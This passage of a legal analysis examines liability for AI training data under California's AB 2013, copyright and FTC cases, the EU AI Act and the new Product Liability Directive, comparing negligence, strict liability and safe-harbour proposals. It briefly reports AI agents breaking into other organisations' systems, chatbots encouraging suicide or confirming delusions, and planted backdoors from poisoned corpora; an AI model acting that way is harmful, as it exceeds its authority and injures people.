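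One possible limit is that the state may require a factual description of what went into a product, but not the recipe or the reasons for it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. Coca-Cola's label, for example, lists "natural flavors" without revealing the formula. The comparison fits a general summary of training data, but would fit less well if California later required every source to be named. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

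By 28 November the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision, so the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends. But a ruling that strict scrutiny applies would put nearly any disclosure law at risk, including the New York and Illinois laws that require safety reports from the largest developers, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other laws less.

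### A description without a check

Even if AB 2013 survives, a developer can comply with it and still be careless. A company could collect billions of pictures from the web, never compare them with the lists of known abuse images, and still obey the law by posting an accurate summary that says it removed duplicates. Another company that removed every match with those lists and filtered out weapons research would break the law if it posted its summary a month late, although its model would be much safer. A court deciding whether either company took reasonable care over its data should give the summary little weight.

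In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, defends the law on safety grounds. It argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has removed it. Secrecy is certainly an obstacle, but on this point AB 2013 requires developers to state only whether they cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose. A phrase as vague as "filtered for safety" would presumably satisfy that requirement.

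The law may encourage care indirectly, because a developer can't describe its sources and dates unless somebody wrote them down. xAI told the court that full compliance would mean locating and cataloguing information about its datasets, at a cost that rises with the age of the model. That is a real burden, but a company that had kept internal provenance records from the start would avoid much of it. Such records would also help a company report where abuse images came from, which Amazon left out of its reports.

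Hattingh mentions that information about sources can help outsiders judge the risk of data poisoning. But publishing a full list of websites would also show poisoners where to plant documents. He suggests that disclosure to regulators instead of the public could meet some of the need, and that seems better for a precise list of sources.

### Negligence per se

A plaintiff might try to use a missing or false summary as proof of negligence. Under section 669 of the Evidence Code, California's version of negligence per se, courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and the violation caused death or injury to a person or property. The harm must be of the kind the statute was designed to prevent, and the person harmed must belong to the class it was designed to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to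 obey the law would have done.

California's defence of AB 2013 makes this route harder. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the attorney general's brief, which says that the summaries will "help consumers decide if they will use a generative AI model". That purpose supports treating the summaries as commercial speech, but it also suggests that the protected class is people choosing a model. Jane Doe 1 did not choose Grok, nor did somebody killed by a pathogen that a stranger designed with a model's help choose that model. Their injuries fall outside the statute's purpose, much as the loss of the barges in *The T.J. Hooper* fell outside the purpose of the radio statute.

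The strongest case would involve a person who relied on the model. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can safely combine two medicines, and the developer has unlawfully left the data's collection dates out of its summary. The data ends before doctors discovered that the combination is dangerous, and she takes both and falls ill. She has a physical injury and belongs to the class the law protects. But she would still have to persuade a jury that she would have read the dates and changed her mind, and few people would check the summary before asking a question. A hospital's purchasing officer would be more likely to read it, but then the injured patient would not be the person who chose the model.

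The statute fits financial losses much better. A business might pay for a model believing that its training data was licensed, then learn that it wasn't and have to replace the product. AB 2013 seems designed for this kind of customer. But section 669 would not ordinarily help, because the loss is purely economic, and the business would do better to sue over the contract or any false statement about the data. Breach of AB 2013 is therefore unlikely to count as negligence per se for most of the physical harms that badly chosen training data might cause.

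### Bartz v. Anthropic

The source of data matters much more in some areas of law. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for copyright infringement on behalf of a large class. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries and kept them in a permanent collection, whether or not it used them for training.

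In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on these acts separately. Training a model on the books was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent, because the model learned from them to produce something different. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use. Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, and buying a copy later would not excuse the earlier piracy, though it might reduce the damages. Two digital copies of the same novel could therefore have opposite legal consequences depending on where Anthropic got them, even though they would affect a model identically.

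The potential damages were enormous. American copyright law lets owners of registered works claim a fixed sum without proving any financial loss, normally at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The class eventually covered about 482,000 works, so the range was roughly

482,000 × $750 ≈ $360 million to 482,000 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy any model.

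Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors who lost a similar case against Meta asked for permission to appeal, arguing that courts had already issued divergent rulings.

*Bartz* is a copyright case, not a negligence case, and a copyright owner doesn't have to prove carelessness or the physical harm on which most negligence claims depend. A lawful source also doesn't make data safe, since a model learns the same facts from a virology textbook whether the developer bought it or stole it. *Bartz* is still useful for negligence because it shows that a court can examine how a developer collected its data separately from what the model later did. Jane Doe 1's claim over the copying of abuse images has the same structure. A developer can separate the lawful part of a corpus from the rest only if it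 knows where each file came from.

### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has gone further and made companies delete models. It accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled claims that its weight-loss app for children had collected their information without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the data and any models built from it.

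The FTC accused Everalbum of deception and WW of breaking a children's privacy law. These were not negligence cases either, and the FTC did not have to prove that a model had injured anyone. It reasoned that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use, and deleting the files alone would have left that benefit in place.

The possibility of such an order gives developers a strong financial reason to record their sources. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model cost $100 million to train and that doubtful data creates a 2 per cent chance that the developer will have to delete the model. The expected loss is $2 million, which would pay for a good deal of record-keeping. But in a negligence case, that $2 million should not count towards L in Hand's formula, because L measures harm to other people and the developer would be losing its own property. A plaintiff would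 still have to show that better records would have prevented an injury.

Such an order would also do little about an open-weight model that strangers had already downloaded.

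## European rules on data quality and defective software

The European Union's AI Act sets standards for training data in some uses of AI, whereas California's AB 2013 only requires developers to describe their data. The Act is a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. A separate EU law on defective products makes it easier for injured people to obtain evidence and prove their case. The EU has dropped a third measure, which would have let courts presume that bad data caused a system's harmful output.

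### Article 10 of the AI Act

The strictest data rules cover systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, these include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps a robot perform surgery. A general chatbot is usually outside this category.

Article 10 applies to the datasets that a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) uses for training, validation and testing. These datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. How good the data has to be depends on the system's intended purpose. X-rays from one Finnish hospital may be enough for software that only that hospital will use, but not for software sold throughout Europe.

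Article 10 also requires providers to have procedures covering the origin of the data, its labelling and cleaning, and the assumptions behind it, such as the assumption that a patient's medical bills show how ill the patient is. Providers must look for biases that could endanger people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, try to correct them, and identify gaps in the data. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning, where appropriate.

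In effect, EU legislators have decided that these precautions are worth their burden for every high-risk system, whereas a court using Hand's formula would have to decide that in each case. But "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" leave much of that judgment open, since someone still has to decide how much more data a reasonable provider would have collected.

Article 10 mainly targets data that is missing, wrong or one-sided. It does little to keep out data that could help someone build a weapon, because a dangerous virology paper may be both relevant and accurate.

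### Rules for general-purpose models

The Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok, are more relevant to dangerous knowledge. Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", but they must still publish the summary.

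In the technical documentation, the provider has to explain where the data came from, how it filtered the data and how it detects unsuitable sources. This information is much closer to what a negligence plaintiff needs than anything AB 2013 requires. But the documentation isn't public, and the provider hands it over only if the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority asks for it.

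The Commission published a template for the public summary in July 2025. A provider has to name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content scraped from them. Small companies only have to list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers also have to describe how they removed illegal content, such as child abuse images. A general description is enough, so the summary may not show whether a provider compared its images with the lists of known abuse images. OpenAI's vague description of its filtering for GPT-6 Astra comes from one of these summaries.

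A voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise that their crawlers will not bypass paywalls, will obey website owners' machine-readable requests to stay out, and will avoid sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial pirates. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code.

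The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" behind such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Kierans and colleagues). Signatories have to assess, among other dangers, whether the model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The Code's examples of how to do so include filtering the training data, refusals and monitoring. Under the Code, safeguards should also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, which in practice favours data filtering in open-weight models.

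Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in American negligence cases. An American plaintiff could therefore cite the Code to show that filtering is a recognised precaution. The defendant would reply, fairly, that the Code allows developers to choose other precautions.

### What applies in December 2026

In 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amending regulation left the data governance duties unchanged. The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The delay matters a good deal to an injured person, because nobody can break Article 10 before it applies.

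| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 53 duties, including the public summary | In force since August 2025 for new models; older models have until August 2027 |
| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 10 for uses such as recruitment and exam scoring | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10 for AI in regulated products | Starts in August 2028 |
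| New Product Liability Directive | Covers products new to the market after 9 December 2026 |

The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

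The best-known inquiries concern incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how they had changed their safety practices. Neither account mentions fines or questions about training data.

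Even a large fine would not compensate anyone, because it goes to the public purse. The Act leaves compensation to other laws.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sued for negligence under national law. It defined a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law", and so relied on duties that already existed elsewhere. A person suing the provider of a high-risk system would have had to show that:

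1. the provider had broken one of several duties in the AI Act, the first of which was to use data that met the quality standards in Article 10;
2. this breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output;
3. the output had caused the damage.

Under the proposal, the court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, which Garcia would have found hard to prove. The provider would have had to rebut the presumption, perhaps by training a second model on better data. It could also have avoided the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

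Under the proposal, claimants would still have had to prove the breach, unless the provider disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence. The court could then have presumed the breach. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (Narayanan and Potkewitz, 2024) overstates the proposal when it suggests that claimants would not have had to prove fault.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

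The proposal's withdrawal matters least to people with physical injuries, because the new law on defective products contains similar presumptions. It matters more to someone like a woman whose job application is rejected by software trained mainly on men's CVs. She has suffered discrimination and perhaps a financial loss, but product liability covers neither on its own, so she must prove causation under ordinary national rules. The proposal would also have helped people who sued a careless user of AI, such as an employer or a bank, instead of the company that made the system.

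In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover the testing and development of AI, which could include choosing training data. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Her reply doesn't answer the complaint about compensation. In Jahangir's interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discussed the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies behind one AI system.

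### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually known as the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. The new directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. Software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway had to work out a similar result for a single app.

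The directive excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. A training dataset probably counts as information, so a publisher such as LAION would not normally be liable for it as a product. A claimant could argue that the dataset is a component of the model, because the definition of a component includes any intangible item that a manufacturer integrates into a product. But a finished model contains weights, not the original files, and courts will have to decide whether training a model on a dataset counts as integrating it.

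A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard is closer to America's consumer-expectations test than to section 2(b) of the Restatement, and the claimant does not have to describe a reasonable alternative design. A claimant could therefore point to a model's dangerous behavior and would not have to specify a better corpus. But proof that a better product exists does not by itself establish a defect, and a warning does not make a defective product safe.

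The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property that its owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Injury includes psychological harm that doctors recognise and certify. The directive is therefore more generous than ordinary American negligence law to someone who becomes seriously mentally ill because of a chatbot but suffers no physical injury. It doesn't cover distress short of illness or purely economic loss.

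### Disclosure and presumptions

The developer holds most documents about a model's training data. In much of continental Europe, claimants have had weaker rights to such documents than Americans have in discovery. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by letting only a few people see them. The developer may also have to compile new documents from its records. A claimant could sensibly ask for a breakdown of sources and the filters' error rates, which would be easier to obtain and understand than the whole corpus.

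Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but in some situations the court presumes part of the case.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
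| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The second works much like negligence per se, and the last seems the most useful for claims about training data. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof excessively difficult, and say the claimant need not explain how a particular system's characteristics make proof difficult.

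The first presumption has a gap because developers must disclose only evidence at their disposal. A developer that never recorded the origin of its data may have nothing to hand over. The claimant could argue that the missing records make proof excessively difficult. The AI Act's documentation duties should also make it harder for a large developer to say that it has no records.

### Defects that nobody could discover

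A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This state-of-the-art defence is much narrower than proof of reasonable care. The court considers the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a developer can't defend itself by showing that its competitors were equally ignorant. A published method could count against the developer even if no company had adopted it, although Choi would not expect a reasonable modeller to use such research.

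The relevant period for this defence continues for as long as the developer can update the model. New research could therefore defeat the defence for a chatbot that has been online for years. Member states can also exclude the defence for particular types of product in the public interest.

The hardest case is a hidden backdoor, because a developer knows that somebody may have poisoned its corpus but may have no way to find out whether anybody did. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem in 1995, in a case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. The court rejected the defence under the old law because producers already knew that bottles could have such cracks, even if they could not detect this one. On that reasoning, the developer of a poisoned model would be liable. It could reply, as in America, that its corpus was part of the design, whereas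 a crack is a manufacturing fault.

Under the directive, the developer could not reduce its liability by blaming whoever poisoned the data, though it could in some American states. A manufacturer owes the injured person full compensation even if someone else's act contributed to the damage.

### Free and open-source models

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A non-profit such as EleutherAI would probably qualify. If a company builds one of its models into a product, the company, not the non-profit, is liable for defects in the model. The company therefore has a strong reason to ask what data the non-profit used.

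A business that releases a model free of charge has less protection. The directive covers free products supplied as part of a commercial activity, which might include a model that a company gives away to attract customers to its paid services. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who is about to release his own app, thinks the business context probably matters more than the price. Many open-weight models may also fail to meet the definition of open source, because their developers restrict how people use them or do not share the code behind them.

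These rules apply more widely than American product liability law, which Ramakrishnan thinks would not cover many free releases. But they leave a gap where the argument for filtering out weapons knowledge is strongest. If a non-profit publishes a powerful model and a criminal downloads it directly, there may be no commercial manufacturer for the victim to sue. The victim would then have to rely on national negligence law, without the directive's presumptions.

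### Member states' progress

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The German parliament passed its new act on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. According to Januschewsky, Austria had only a ministerial draft on 4 December. The consultation on it had ended three weeks earlier, but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

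Until a state passes a law implementing the directive, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and someone who still received no compensation might be able to claim it from the state.

The new directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December, and the old one covers those that reached it before that date. Read literally, neither covers a product launched on 9 December. Austria's draft avoids this gap by covering products launched after 8 December.

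Models already on the market stay under the old law, which did not make clear whether software was a product. The new law applies to them only if the developer substantially modifies them. Retraining a model on different data could count as a substantial modification, particularly if it created a danger the developer had not considered in its original risk assessment.

### A missed skin cancer

Suppose a company trains software to recognise skin cancer, using photographs that nearly all show pale skin. It starts selling the software to European hospitals in 2027. The software detects 90 per cent of cancers on pale skin but only 60 per cent on dark skin (the figures are invented). A doctor uses it to check a dark-skinned patient's mole, and it classifies the mole as harmless. By the time another doctor finds the cancer, it has spread, and the patient needs much more extensive surgery.

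Under the directive, the patient can sue the company, or its importer if the company is outside the EU. People are entitled to expect a diagnostic tool sold for all patients to work reasonably well on all of them, so the gap in performance is good evidence of a defect. The patient could use published tests to show that the claim is plausible, then ask for the company's own results and how many photographs showed dark skin. If the company disobeyed a disclosure order, the court would presume a defect.

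Article 10 of the AI Act would be the ideal rule for the patient to cite, since the photographs were plainly unrepresentative, but it won't apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028. Even then, it generally won't cover a system already on sale unless the company significantly changes the design. The EU's existing medical device rules require clinical evidence that a device works for its intended patients. If the company broke those rules, the court could presume a defect.

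The state-of-the-art defence would fail because the company could have discovered the problem by testing the software on photographs of dark skin. Blaming the first doctor for trusting the result would not help either, though the company might later recover part of the money from the hospital.

An American patient suing for negligence would have to show that a reasonable company would have collected better data. Suppose that more photographs would have cost $1 million and raised detection on dark skin from 60 to 75 per cent. If the software examines 1,000 dark-skinned people with cancer over its lifetime, it would find 150 more cancers. At $100,000 of harm for each late diagnosis, the better data would have prevented

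150 × $100,000 = $15 million

of harm, so leaving it out was clearly negligent under Hand's formula. Discovery would give the patient access to the company's records. Federal law might still block the claim if the Food and Drug Administration had approved the software through its most demanding procedure, but most AI diagnostic tools go through a lighter one that usually leaves such claims intact.

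Causation could defeat the patient anyway. The original software misses 40 per cent of cancers on dark skin and the better version would miss 25 per cent. If the better version would find everything that the original finds, the chance that it would have caught this patient's cancer is

(0.40 − 0.25) / 0.40 = 37.5 per cent

That is less than the American standard of more likely than not. The same calculation would apply to every other patient whose cancer was missed, so the company could be negligent towards all of them and pay none of them. Courts in some states award compensation for a lost chance of recovery, but mostly in malpractice suits against doctors. If better data would have raised detection to 85 per cent, the figure would be 62.5 per cent and the patient could win.

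In Europe a national court would first presume that the defect caused the late diagnosis, because a missed cancer is typical of software that works badly on dark skin. The company would then have to produce the 37.5 per cent figure itself, and the court would have to decide whether it was enough to rebut the presumption.

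## Who should set the standard of care

European legislators wrote many of their rules on training data in advance, while American courts would mostly have to decide afterwards, in each lawsuit, what a careful developer would have done. Legal scholars disagree about whose judgment the courts should rely on.

### Courts advised by regulators

Pasquale (2019), in *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development*, argued that a firm that trains a system on faulty data should compensate the people it harms, and should also pay punitive damages if it uses such data repeatedly or wilfully. By faulty data he meant data that is inaccurate or inappropriate. Medical records are often inaccurate or ambiguous. "MS" can stand for mitral stenosis, multiple sclerosis, morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, so a system trained on records from several hospitals might mistake a painkiller for a heart condition. Data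 is inappropriate if it doesn't represent the people the system will judge, if somebody obtained it illegally, or if it rests on a dubious inference, such as that a person's face shows whether they are a criminal.

Pasquale modelled the duty on the law of hospitals. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a hospital owes duties of its own to its patients, whatever its contracts with doctors and suppliers say. One of these duties is to take reasonable care to maintain safe equipment, and Pasquale thinks a firm should take similar care in selecting its sources of data. A plaintiff could then blame the firm's system for choosing data and would not have to identify the person who made the mistake. That would help the plaintiff if the firm had classified the people who cleaned its data as independent contractors.

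He doubted that judges could develop the standard alone, because he expected most cases to settle before trial, as Garcia's case later did. So he wanted regulators to publish standards that courts could use as evidence. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already works this way in some states. Patients can't sue under it, but several courts have let them cite its rules to show how a careful clinic would have handled their records.

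HIPAA practice also requires a clinic to record where it got its data and where it sent it. Pasquale gives an example of why AI vendors should do the same. A vendor that still relies on a 2020 voice database in 2025, when better ones exist, may be at fault for not updating it. But if the vendor never recorded which database it used, nobody would know where to look for the problem.

This approach is weak because it depends on a regulator having set a standard, and American regulators have published little on pretraining data that a court could apply directly. NIST's taxonomy of poisoning attacks expressly sets no legal standard. Pasquale's categories also fit general chatbots less well than systems that classify people. Like Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, they don't cover text that is accurate but dangerous. A regulator would have to define that hazard separately, as the proposed Biosecurity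 Data Levels do for biology.

### The profession's own custom

AI developers could also set the standard themselves, as doctors and lawyers do. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that the jury in a malpractice case may ask only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customs, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it can find that everybody in a trade is careless. An expert usually has to testify to what those customs are, and a method that most practitioners dislike can still be acceptable if a recognised minority uses it.

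Choi stresses that this standard is neither higher nor lower than reasonable care, since a profession may expect more of its members than a jury would on some points and less on others. Nor is it a reward for prestige. Courts first applied it to medicine and law when neither was especially well regarded, because jurors who saw a dead patient or a lost case too readily blamed the professional. He thinks it suits an occupation that meets three conditions:

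1. its practitioners have to rely heavily on judgment, because the underlying science is uncertain;
2. some bad outcomes are unavoidable, even when the practitioner is competent;
3. society needs the service anyway.

AI developers easily meet the condition about bad outcomes. Choi finds the condition about judgment harder to apply, and thinks ordinary programmers meet it more clearly. A programmer designs every path through a program, any of which can contain an error, and there are too many paths to test. An AI developer mostly adjusts a few settings in existing software, and the data determines the rest. The resulting model also behaves smoothly enough that its results on a sample of cases fairly indicate its results on similar ones. Experts should therefore find it easier to agree on how to test a model than on how to test a program.

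Choi expects much of the work on data to become standard too, because a lot of it is routine and many developers reuse datasets that others have compiled. He distinguishes three kinds of bad data. Incorrect data includes mislabelled pictures, and he expects standard labelling schemes and certified datasets to remove much of the guesswork in labelling. Insufficient data leaves gaps, as when a face recognition system was trained on too few dark-skinned faces. Developers can often find these gaps by testing, but may make matters worse if they carelessly fill them with altered copies of existing examples. Illegitimate data includes private records taken without consent and arrest records shaped by biased policing. Better procedures might solve the consent problem, but some critics think the bias in arrest records can't be fixed.

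Later research partly supports Choi's prediction. The experiments on weapons filters measured what a filter removes and how it affects the model's other abilities, so experts could plausibly agree on a test. They are further from agreeing on one for planted text, since nobody can reliably measure how much of it remains in a corpus. Even with a perfect test, a developer would still have to decide how much virology to give up for a given reduction in risk. That decision weighs the interests of researchers against those of potential victims, and AI developers have no special expertise in making it.

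Custom would also be harder to prove for AI developers than for surgeons. Surgeons train together and publish their methods, so an expert can describe what most of them do, but AI companies keep their filters secret. And if a few respected developers trained on barely filtered data, a defendant could call them a recognised minority, and the jury could not then decide that the practice itself was negligent, as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

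### Liability without fault

Choi doubts that AI developers meet the remaining condition. When he was writing, AI services were only beginning to enter common use, and people could manage without them. His advice for the time being is therefore to hold developers strictly liable for the harm their AI causes. (Ramakrishnan cites the article simply as a proposal for a professional standard, which leaves out this advice.)

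Choi uses early aviation as a precedent. In 1938 the American Law Institute classed flying as an ultrahazardous activity because aircraft were harder to control than cars, could do serious harm in a crash, and were not yet a common or essential means of transport. Strict liability for flying faded as it became safer and more ordinary. Choi expects AI to follow a similar course, with courts eventually applying the malpractice standard to decisions that depend on judgment, and ordinary reasonable care wherever experts can agree on a baseline.

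Other scholars favour narrower versions of strict liability. Ramakrishnan mentions Renee Henson, who defends it for catastrophic harm, and Matthew Scherer, who would ordinarily apply it to AI that a dedicated agency has not certified as safe. Under Scherer's rule, the agency would in effect set the standard of care for developers that wanted to avoid strict liability.

The main advantage of strict liability for someone injured by a badly trained model is that it changes what they have to prove. A negligence plaintiff has to show that a model trained on better data would not have done the harm. Under strict liability, the plaintiff instead has to show that the harm would not have happened without the model, so Garcia would not have needed to describe a better corpus. Courts would also not have to decide whether the developer had filtered its data well enough. The developer would decide how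 much to spend on curation, and because it would pay for any remaining harm, it would have a reason to look for precautions that no judge had thought of.

The rule works less well when the harm is larger than the developer can pay for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 500 chance of contributing to an attack that causes $10 billion of harm. A $5 million filter would prevent 60 per cent of such attacks, so it is worth $12 million to the public. But the developer has only $4 billion. Under strict liability, the filter saves the developer

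0.6 × 1/500 × $4 billion = $4.8 million

which is less than the filter costs, so the developer leaves it out. Under negligence, a developer that installs the filter owes nothing, so installing it saves the whole expected liability:

1/500 × $4 billion = $8 million

Negligence gives the better result here only if courts usually recognise leaving out the filter as careless and victims can usually prove causation. If fewer than about five in eight claims succeeded, the developer would leave it out under negligence as well. Compulsory insurance would be another way to deal with the problem.

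Ramakrishnan's main reply to strict liability is that it can lead developers to remove knowledge that benefits society, because they don't capture all of the benefit. Suppose a model's knowledge of virology earns its developer $10 million, gives vaccine researchers and their patients another $40 million in benefits they don't pay for, and causes $20 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains $30 million overall, but a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million, so it would remove the knowledge. A court applying negligence can count the benefit to patients when it decides whether keeping virology papers in the training data was reasonable.

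That is a good argument against strict liability for useful knowledge, but without strict liability the injured people would bear $20 million of harm for everyone else's benefit. A government could instead impose strict liability and subsidise the research. The argument doesn't apply to abuse images, because they have no legitimate benefit.

Choi's own test also supports strict liability less strongly than it did in 2024. In 2026 Ramakrishnan described foundation models working as programmers, research assistants and customer service representatives. This puts the models much closer to common use, even if society could still do without them.

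### Negligence with a malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, but he thinks courts need to change it. He would widen the duty to cover some economic and emotional harm, and make carelessness easier to prove. Suppose a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, or confirms a psychotic man's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he kills her. Lawyers could probably find evidence of carelessness in the company's files. But the search is expensive and uncertain, so the family may settle for too little or never sue.

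Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", the family could reach a jury by showing that the model's behavior was clearly flawed. They would still have to prove injury and causation, but would need no other evidence that the developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Courts already allow a similar inference from accidents that rarely happen without negligence, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window.

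Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of a malfunction: the model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, violates clear public expectations of safety, or contradicts the developer's specific intentions. A backdoor that runs an attacker's program would qualify under all of them. A model that accurately explains a published virology paper is a much harder case, since the model may be doing what its developer intended. The doctrine would not help Jane Doe 1 with her claim that xAI copied pictures of her abuse, because that claim concerns how the company collected data, not how Grok behaved.

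The doctrine would also do little to define careful curation. A jury could find a developer careless without deciding whether the fault lay in the corpus, the fine-tuning or the safeguards, so other developers would learn little from the verdict about which data to remove.

His most serious reservation about both negligence and strict liability is that he expects the fear of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. The developers of Evo 2 warned that further training might defeat their exclusion of viruses, and Reflection disclosed that it had not yet built filters for individual harms. Either statement could help a plaintiff, who would have nothing to quote if the company had written only "filtered for safety". Negligence law only partly corrects for this, because it is hard to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

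Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover these dangers. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts urgently need the power to make developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. He would still keep negligence as a backstop, because the industry might capture its regulator and because the companies have most of the technical expertise.

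### A safe harbour for listed controls

In the Stanford Law School essay that treats a planted backdoor as a manufacturing defect, Eran Kahana separates structural defects, which arise in pretraining, from instructional defects, which somebody introduces later through fine-tuning, prompts or deployment. He would hold the original model's developer responsible for structural defects, because nobody who adapts or deploys the model later can remove them. But if the developer had followed a written list, the AI Data Stewardship Framework, while training the model, a court would presume that it had not been negligent.

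The framework's controls include reviewing licences before using data, documenting where it came from, checking it for anomalies, defending against poisoning, planning for incidents, and being able to make a model "unlearn" particular material. The developer would also need board oversight and exercises in which testers attack its pretraining process. Kahana would add a certificate, issued before anyone licenses the model, that records which biases and privacy risks the developer tested for and what it did about them.

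A plaintiff could overcome the presumption by showing that the developer knew of a specific risk and failed to implement or maintain the control designed to address it. If this is the only way to rebut the presumption, it protects developers too much. A plaintiff would lose even after proving that a properly applied control was useless, or that any competent developer would have known of a risk this developer missed. Ordinary negligence law does not excuse that kind of ignorance, and a rule that did would give developers even more reason not to look for risks.

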